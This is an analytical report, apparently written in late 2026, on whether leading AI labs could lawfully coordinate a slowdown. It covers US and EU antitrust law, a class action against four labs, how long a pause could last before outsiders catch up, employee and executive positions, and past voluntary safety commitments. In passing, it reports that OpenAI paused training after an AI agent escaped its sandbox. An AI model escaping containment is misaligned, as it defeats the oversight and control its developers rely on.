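Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was an exception.

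Labs that agreed to pause would make a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might treat them more leniently, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from a lab. But the same fact is a reason to doubt that preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit under the rule of reason, which concerns effects on competition. Preventing a catastrophe is not obviously such an effect.

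A mission to benefit humanity would not help much either. The NCAA and the engineers' society lost their antitrust cases even though they were non-profit associations with public purposes.

If OpenAI carried out only the first part of its stop-and-assist clause, and stopped competing with a rival that was close to AGI, it would be acting alone and would not break Section 1. But it could assist the rival only with the rival's consent, and Felstead argues that such a deal could be an illegal agreement to limit output. OpenAI could therefore safely stop competing, which is the larger sacrifice, but might need legal advice before giving the assistance that would make stopping useful.

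### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, in breach of Section 1. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, and are asking for treble damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

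The plaintiffs argue that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their account, Amodei made the offer in his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it by responding favourably the same day. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

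The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The plaintiffs present Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence of intent.

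The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety, as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs object to the companies making the rules themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

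The case has several weaknesses. The public statements do not specify a speed, a date or a limit, and chief executives who all like an idea have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence, because it concerns private work between rivals. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the three labs discussed slowing down, not just testing or safety standards, which they are generally allowed to discuss.

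The plaintiffs will also find it hard to prove a loss. They sued six days after the alleged offer, and an agreement made in that week could hardly have delayed a product. OpenAI did pause training in September, but it could say it paused because an AI agent had escaped its sandbox. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, and how much more a subscriber would have paid for it. They might have a better chance of winning an order against future coordination, but they would still have to prove an agreement.

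US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even if those rules would reduce competition. Much of what the labs said in September was a request of this kind. The request for a waiver also doesn't clearly show guilt, since a company may ask for one simply because its lawyers are unsure what the law allows. Counting such requests as evidence of guilt would give companies a reason not to ask.

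News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling by early December 2026, so the case is probably still at an early stage. It already gives some support to Felstead's argument that legal uncertainty deters cooperation, since four companies were sued just for talking about a slowdown. However, OpenAI and Anthropic still discussed common limits in public in November and December.

### The request for an exemption

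Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration replied that the companies were digging a moat, meaning they wanted to protect their position from competitors.

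American antitrust officials have been sceptical of letting AI companies work together. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. On 15 September the chair of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

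Some members of Congress were more receptive. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time of the lawsuit.

Critics outside the government also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion has a sound economic basis, because labs that agreed to train fewer models would save billions of dollars while their customers went on paying, which is how a cartel makes money. In Gan's model of the race, the rule that cut the risk of catastrophe most also maximised the labs' joint payoff. A court or regulator could not tell from the labs' accounts alone whether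 they had slowed down for safety or for profit.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on whom it binds. If it applied only to the three leaders, Meta and the Chinese developers could catch up. If every developer had to follow rules written by the leaders, newcomers might never catch up. The "moat" objection is much stronger in the second case, although that version would also be better at preventing a race.

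### Whether existing law is enough

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts this question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). It published their answers without names.

One of them thought that general rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries had often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another admitted that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation, but saw little reason to clutter the law with special exceptions. A third believed developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid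 Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

One expert objected to agencies letting safety benefits make up for lost competition. The expert thought *Professional Engineers* might rule this out, and feared that companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals. Guidance seemed better than an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed one or the other.

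Felstead wants clearer protection because the mere possibility of a lawsuit can stop a cautious company from cooperating. A lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation even if they expected to win. He does not want to exempt labs from antitrust scrutiny in general, and notes that parts of the AI industry are already highly concentrated.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people often have different agreements in mind. Existing law is probably good enough for sharing findings, testing models and setting open standards, and guidance could settle most remaining doubts. It is not good enough for a binding pause or a cap on capabilities research, which would do the most to move effort into safety but also give critics the most reason to fear a cartel.

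### Ways to protect an agreement

The table compares the main forms of protection, most of which Felstead proposes or discusses. NCRPA stands for the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law that encourages competitors to do research together.

| Protection | Who must act | What labs would gain | Main weakness for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the labs' request | A statement of whether it intends to sue | Other plaintiffs can still sue |
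| New guidelines on collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | A clearer idea of what the agencies will accept | Does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Existing NCRPA | Labs, by notifying the agencies | Rule of reason, and no treble damages | Excludes limits on output |
| Amended NCRPA | Congress | The same protection for some pauses | Labs could still lose under the rule of reason |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Congress | Freedom to exchange information and assistance | Might not cover a promise to stop work |
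| Defense Production Act agreement | President | A special defence against antitrust claims | Needs the President's approval |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | No antitrust problem if labs comply | Needs a new law |

The NCRPA is the most developed starting point. It covers joint experiments, model testing and the exchange of research information, and also protects standards organisations. Labs that notify the agencies of a joint venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, so in the earlier example they would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. They may also recover their legal fees if they win.

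But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the parties market or provide their products, or that restrict their other research when this isn't needed to protect proprietary information. A pause or a cap on capabilities research would probably fall under one or both exclusions. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow output limits clearly linked to reducing a risk. Labs would have to agree on them through a transparent process that outsiders could review, and each limit would need an end date and a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

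Felstead's amendment would give labs a reason to write promises precise enough for rivals to rely on. At present, precise terms mainly help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Under the amendment, they would also help the labs show that their agreement qualified for protection.

Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption might cover OpenAI lending safety researchers to a rival, but it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's promise to stop competing.

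The agencies can act faster than Congress. In 2000 they issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 as outdated. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance. The inquiry covers all industries, but according to Felstead, several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI labs.

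Ordinary antitrust policy fits a pause poorly, as the old guidelines show. They contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One applied if the partners had no more than 20% of the market, and another if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. A pause that met the second condition would leave out at least three capable developers, who could race ahead, but including them would make the pause more effective and put it outside the safety zone. New guidance would need a different test, perhaps based on the danger the pause addressed and how long it lasted.

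Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter now. The department might say that it does not intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking because they fear the last answer, which would leave them no better protected and might draw attention to their plans. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention. Its recent hostility to an exemption makes asking about a joint pause even less attractive, but labs could start by asking about something modest, such as joint testing of unreleased models.

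A legal duty to pause would remove almost all of the competition-law problem, because labs that obey the same law are not conspiring. It would also address the *Buist* plaintiffs' objection to private rules, since they accept public ones.

### The same agreement in Europe

US labs sell their models in Europe, so they would also have to comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and mentions those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording fits a joint pause or a research cap even better than the Sherman Act's does. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

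However, EU law has a clearer way to allow agreements that restrict competition but bring benefits. Such an agreement can be legal if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. Around 2000, the European Commission used these conditions to let manufacturers agree to stop making their least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. Labs could argue that an agreement to pause a dangerous kind of model is similar.

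The washing-machine comparison would help most with a narrow pause, because the manufacturers went on competing to sell better machines, whereas labs that stopped all frontier training would suspend much of their competition. The EU also has an exemption for joint research and development, but it is designed for companies that work together to produce something new and would be a poor fit for an agreement to do less research. Labs may not need an agreement on model evaluations and incident reporting, because the EU's AI Act already requires both from providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

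## Who would have to join, and what governments can add

Even a lawful agreement would bind only the labs that signed it. If one capable developer stayed out, the others could slow down only until it caught up, so the value of the agreement would depend largely on how far behind that developer was.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the outsider is six months behind the leaders and keeps developing at the speed everyone had before the agreement. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up after six months. If they continue at half speed, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after a year, in which they have made six months of progress. Either way, the leaders have delayed their own progress by six months when the outsider catches up.

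If the outsider is *L* months behind and the leaders slow to a fraction *k* of their old speed, the outsider catches up after *L*/(1 − *k*) months. By then the leaders have been delayed by *L* months, whatever the value of *k*, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't gain more time.

The same limit applies to how long an agreement can delay the first dangerous model. However much the leaders slow down, the outsider will build one *L* months after the leaders would have built theirs without an agreement. An agreement therefore gains no time if it leaves out a rival who is level with the leaders, but it could gain two years if it leaves out only developers who are two years behind.

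Amodei accepted this limit in his September essay. He warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He also hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers "an extra year or two", but current estimates put the lead well below that.

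### How far behind the outsiders are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The day of measurement matters a lot because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

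Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which helps explain the spread. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer figures are probably closer to the truth.

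The table shows how long a slowdown could last before each outsider drew level.

| Outsider | Months behind | If leaders stop | At half speed | At three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab level with the leaders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Best open-weight models, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

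Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the gaps between the leading American labs. Those gaps are probably smaller than the gap to Kimi, since these labs often overtake one another. If so, an agreement that left out any one of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would gain almost no time, and one without Meta or xAI might not gain much more.

The table assumes that outsiders keep up their old speed, but some would slow down too. Many learn from the leaders' published methods or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose the leaders go at half speed and an outsider three months behind drops to three-quarter speed. It then needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, and the leaders gain six months instead of three. American policy could also widen the gap. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up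 to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). But engineers and customers who wanted faster progress might move to the outsider and speed it up.

Unreleased models add to the uncertainty about how far ahead the leaders are. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If the leaders did, their lead is longer than it appears, but an outsider could also have a better model than the one it has published.

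The United States has three leading frontier developers, while China has "a rotating cast of dozens", according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). If American labs persuaded Moonshot and DeepSeek to sign an agreement, another Chinese developer could take their place. A private agreement would need dozens of signatures to cover China, and only the Chinese government could realistically secure them all.

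### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Many people inside the labs want governments involved. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees published a petition addressed to the US government rather than to their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

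Their one request was for the US government to back an international effort to create technical methods and rules that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down now, to promise to do so later, or to move staff or computing power into safety. They did not specify a level of danger at which a slowdown should begin. This made the statement easier to sign, because people could support it without agreeing on whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

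The list has since grown to 1,386 names. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count from the evening of publication that shows how uneven the support was. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
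| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Many Meta employees also signed, but xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported, so OpenAI employees who signed were not defying the company.

These are small fractions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, about nine in ten employees signed a letter to get him back. The comparison is a little unfair because that emergency directly threatened their jobs and shares, but it suggests that most staff would more readily defend their company than campaign for a slowdown.

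The statement is stronger evidence than the percentages suggest because some of its signatories direct the research, and a slowdown would need the cooperation of people like them. They include Amodei and several other Anthropic founders; Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen at OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist.

Two of the signatories are relevant to whether a mission to build AGI rules out slowing down. Shane Legg is chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, and Sutskever runs a company whose only planned product is superintelligence. Sutskever added the condition that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

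The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that other signatories had different conditions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A government that acted on the request could therefore not count on all 1,386 signatories to support whatever it built.

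Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement understated the danger. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but objected that the sentence opens with "To realize AI's potential", which implies that the technology is mainly a good thing that needs some extra care. He may be right about the tone. But a blunter text would probably have lost many of the senior signatories, and without them it would have provided little evidence of what the labs might accept.

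### The industry's responses to Amodei

In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked companies for more than support for future tools. Huamani (2026) collected other executives' reactions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Executive | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Condition or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Progress would still be rapid, and pacing does not mean stopping |
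| Elon Musk, SpaceX | In favour: "Dario is right" | Doubts that officials can judge new models, and would have competitors test them |
| Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind | In favour: "the direction is correct" | "The details need working through" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators | "A handful of entities" must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each lab should make sure its own models are safe |
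| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces are enough, without new laws |

Altman was the most specific about what he would give up. He wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work involves significant tradeoffs, and that pacing would be well worth them. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

Zuckerberg's refusal probably matters more than any of the endorsements, because Meta is close enough to the frontier to ruin an agreement by staying out of it. He argued that labs already have a reason to train their models safely, because they face "significant liability" if the models cause harm. Liability works well for ordinary product failures, as the comparison with drug companies suggested, but less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what Meta could pay.

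Meta's position may be less fixed than Zuckerberg's statement implies. Its chief scientist, a vice-president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk all signed the July statement. At SpaceX, the chief executive supports pacing, but few if any staff signed. An agreement would need support from both leaders and senior researchers, and the labs that clearly have both are OpenAI, Anthropic and, probably, Google DeepMind.

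Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and labs would need fewer of them if they trained fewer models. That doesn't make him wrong, but a market rewards safety only when customers can tell when it's missing, and customers can't see how a lab trains its models.

### Whether the leaders should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei as the source of the proposals. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf concluded that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thought that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

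Anthropic's record gives some support to the second charge, since in February it dropped its promise to pause. Whether the proposals favour Anthropic depends on their form. A rule that slows every lab equally keeps them in the same order, which suits the leader, while a capability threshold stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. In September Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, and in November he added thresholds, so his later plan is less self-serving than the one Karpf criticised.

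Karpf's deeper complaint is that companies should not police themselves. He would rather see existing regulators hold them liable for harm. Amodei's November principles partly address this, because they would let government agencies block a training run. The complaint applies more strongly to Hassabis's proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund the new body. But a federal agency oversees the existing authority, and an AI version without such oversight would be much closer to self-regulation.

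The leading labs know the most about their models, so regulators need their help to write good rules. But a regulator that relies on the labs might write rules that suit them. Including academics and other countries, as Nadella suggests, would help, as would public funding for outside testers, but neither would give outsiders the labs' knowledge.

### What governments can add

A government can compel a lab that doesn't want to join. A US law on frontier training would bind Meta even if Zuckerberg opposed it, and every American lab would have to start complying on the same day.

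The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan notes that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. These measures affected who could use a model, but to move effort from capabilities to safety, a government would have to influence research inside the labs, which it has much less experience controlling.

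A government could also protect labs from antitrust claims by making a slowdown a legal duty, and it could give inspectors real authority. Karpf accepts that embedded supervisors can work in banking, but only because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who sits beside its staff and earns $80,000 will eventually apply for one. If the labs pay evaluators competitive salaries instead, the evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

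Public inspectors would not completely solve the pay problem, since governments rarely match technology salaries. But a lab could not dismiss them, and a law could make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

The US government may not be willing to act. The day after Amodei's essay, President Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", as ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". By the next day, he thought the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president", according to *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026).

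Congress was divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but feared losing ground to China. Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. In September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

The odds have improved since then, because Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A law on testing or reporting incidents therefore seems more likely before 2029 than one that forces labs to slow down, unless another serious incident changes the President's mind.

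### The objection about China

Trump and Johnson both raise the most common objection to slowing down, that it would help China. David Sacks made the same argument the day Amodei's essay came out, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having similar doubts.

The objection is correct about a long slowdown by American labs alone, since on the estimates above Chinese developers would catch up after three to eight months of a complete halt. It is much weaker against a short slowdown. If American labs are six months ahead and spend three of those months on safety, they are still three months ahead afterwards. Uncertainty about the size of the lead is a good reason to use only part of it, because a government that planned around an eight-month lead when the real one was three months would discover its mistake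 too late.

Supporters of pacing also argue that a very capable model nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it first. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This argument persuades only people who think loss of control is a real possibility. Someone who thinks the main danger is Chinese military superiority will still want to go as fast as possible.

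An agreement with China would remove the limit that the lead imposes. The international organisation that Altman and Pachocki proposed in June might help to arrange one. But The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the proposal is in tension with their goal of building an automated AI researcher. The proposal also leaves open whether the organisation could overrule a government or OpenAI.

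Some experts suggest something closer to nuclear arms control, in which each country accepts limits and inspections because the other does. One view in thezvi's post is that the United States and China could begin without a global body, because other countries would follow them. It would then be necessary to persuade the Chinese government rather than dozens of Chinese developers.

Inspections could be imperfect as long as they caught cheating early enough. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and inspectors would discover a secret Chinese training programme within two months. The Americans could then resume with at least four months of their lead left. If the programme could stay hidden for eight months, they might already have lost their lead. China would want the same protection, and because it is behind, it would need to discover American cheating sooner.

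The United States and China would probably also disagree about the terms. If both stopped on the same day, China would be agreeing to stay in second place. A common ceiling on capability would let Chinese labs keep working until they reached it while American labs waited, which would be more attractive to Beijing but much harder for Washington to accept. The United States might have to offer something in return for a simultaneous stop, such as looser controls on chip exports, but more chips would also help China catch up if the agreement failed.

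President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September, with AI likely to be on the agenda. Garekar thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, and noted that China was pursuing its own approach to governing AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on an online forum, is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both. But it predicts that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and points out that governments have made efforts on this scale before.

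## What joint commitments have achieved so far

Since 2016, AI companies have made joint promises about safety to one another, to governments and to the public. None was an agreement to slow down, but the record gives some idea of which promises rivals are willing to make and which they keep without enforcement.

### The Partnership on AI and the Asilomar principles

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for studying and sharing good practice. Apple joined in January 2017, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, joined the board the same month. The founders promised to work together to make AI reliable and trustworthy, but they set no targets and appointed nobody to check on members.

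The Partnership later published guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media and the release of large models, and it set up a public database of AI incidents. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The Partnership had never asked companies to change what they researched or how fast, so it probably had little effect on either.

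The first joint statement about racing came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants adopted the 23 principles for AI that at least 90% of them supported. One was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis and Sutskever both signed the principles.

This is roughly what two labs in an assurance game would want to promise each other. But the signatories were individuals who did not bind their employers, and they didn't define corner-cutting or say how teams should cooperate to avoid it. A year later, OpenAI's unilateral stop-and-assist clause addressed the same problem more concretely.

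### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and reward outsiders who found security flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

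The commitments AI companies made in 2023 had no legal force. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists it as a document enacted by a private company. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

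The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released a new model without any duty to test it. When the second group signed, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

The most thorough check of these promises came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled those disagreements.

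The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Meta and Amazon (67% each), Nvidia (50%) and Apple (13%). The results for individual indicators are more informative because they show which kinds of promises companies kept.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
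| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. They had all joined an information-sharing forum through a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, though Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members discussed risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

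The indicator most relevant to moving effort into safety is whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed although it had the highest overall score, so a high score is weak evidence that a lab gave its safety staff much power.

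The companies had also promised to support "advancing AI safety research", without saying how much. A yes-or-no indicator would give the same score to a lab with a third of its researchers on safety and one that publishes a few papers a year. Wang and colleagues found this commitment so vague that they questioned whether such promises mean anything.

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. This matters most for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score there was about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company might have good security and prefer not to describe it. An earlier survey by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues cite, received answers from six of the first seven signatories. It found progress on testing, watermarking and investment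 in safety research, but less on sharing information.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the group that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway. The White House never set up a way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they have changed within about six months of signing.

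### The Frontier Model Forum

A few days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten. They are the companies with the most money and the most advanced models, so their higher scores do not show that membership made them safer.

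In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The Forum lists a first round of grants in April 2024 and new grantees in December 2025. The fund is the clearest case of rivals paying for safety research together, but it is very small. SpaceX's AI business had $10 million in capital expenditure about every seven hours in 2025. The grants pay researchers outside the labs, so they add to safety research without moving any of the labs' own staff or computers into it.

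The Forum has probably done more by getting rivals to exchange information. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, and it published a progress report in February 2026. Outsiders can't judge how much members tell each other, because what they share is confidential.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

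This collaboration worked because all three labs lose customers when someone copies their models. A lab that warns the others about a suspicious pattern of requests gives up very little and benefits from their warnings in return. Unlike a slowdown, this arrangement does not require each lab to trust that the others will hold back.

The effort could still help a future agreement, because a bigger lead over Chinese developers would allow a longer slowdown. But American labs could also use that lead to sell more and keep racing. The collaboration also shows that the three leading labs can exchange sensitive information when they want to, so a lack of suitable channels no longer explains why they share so little about their research plans.

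### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American labs and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe how the company would test for severe risks, where it would set the thresholds for intolerable risk, and how it would stay below them.

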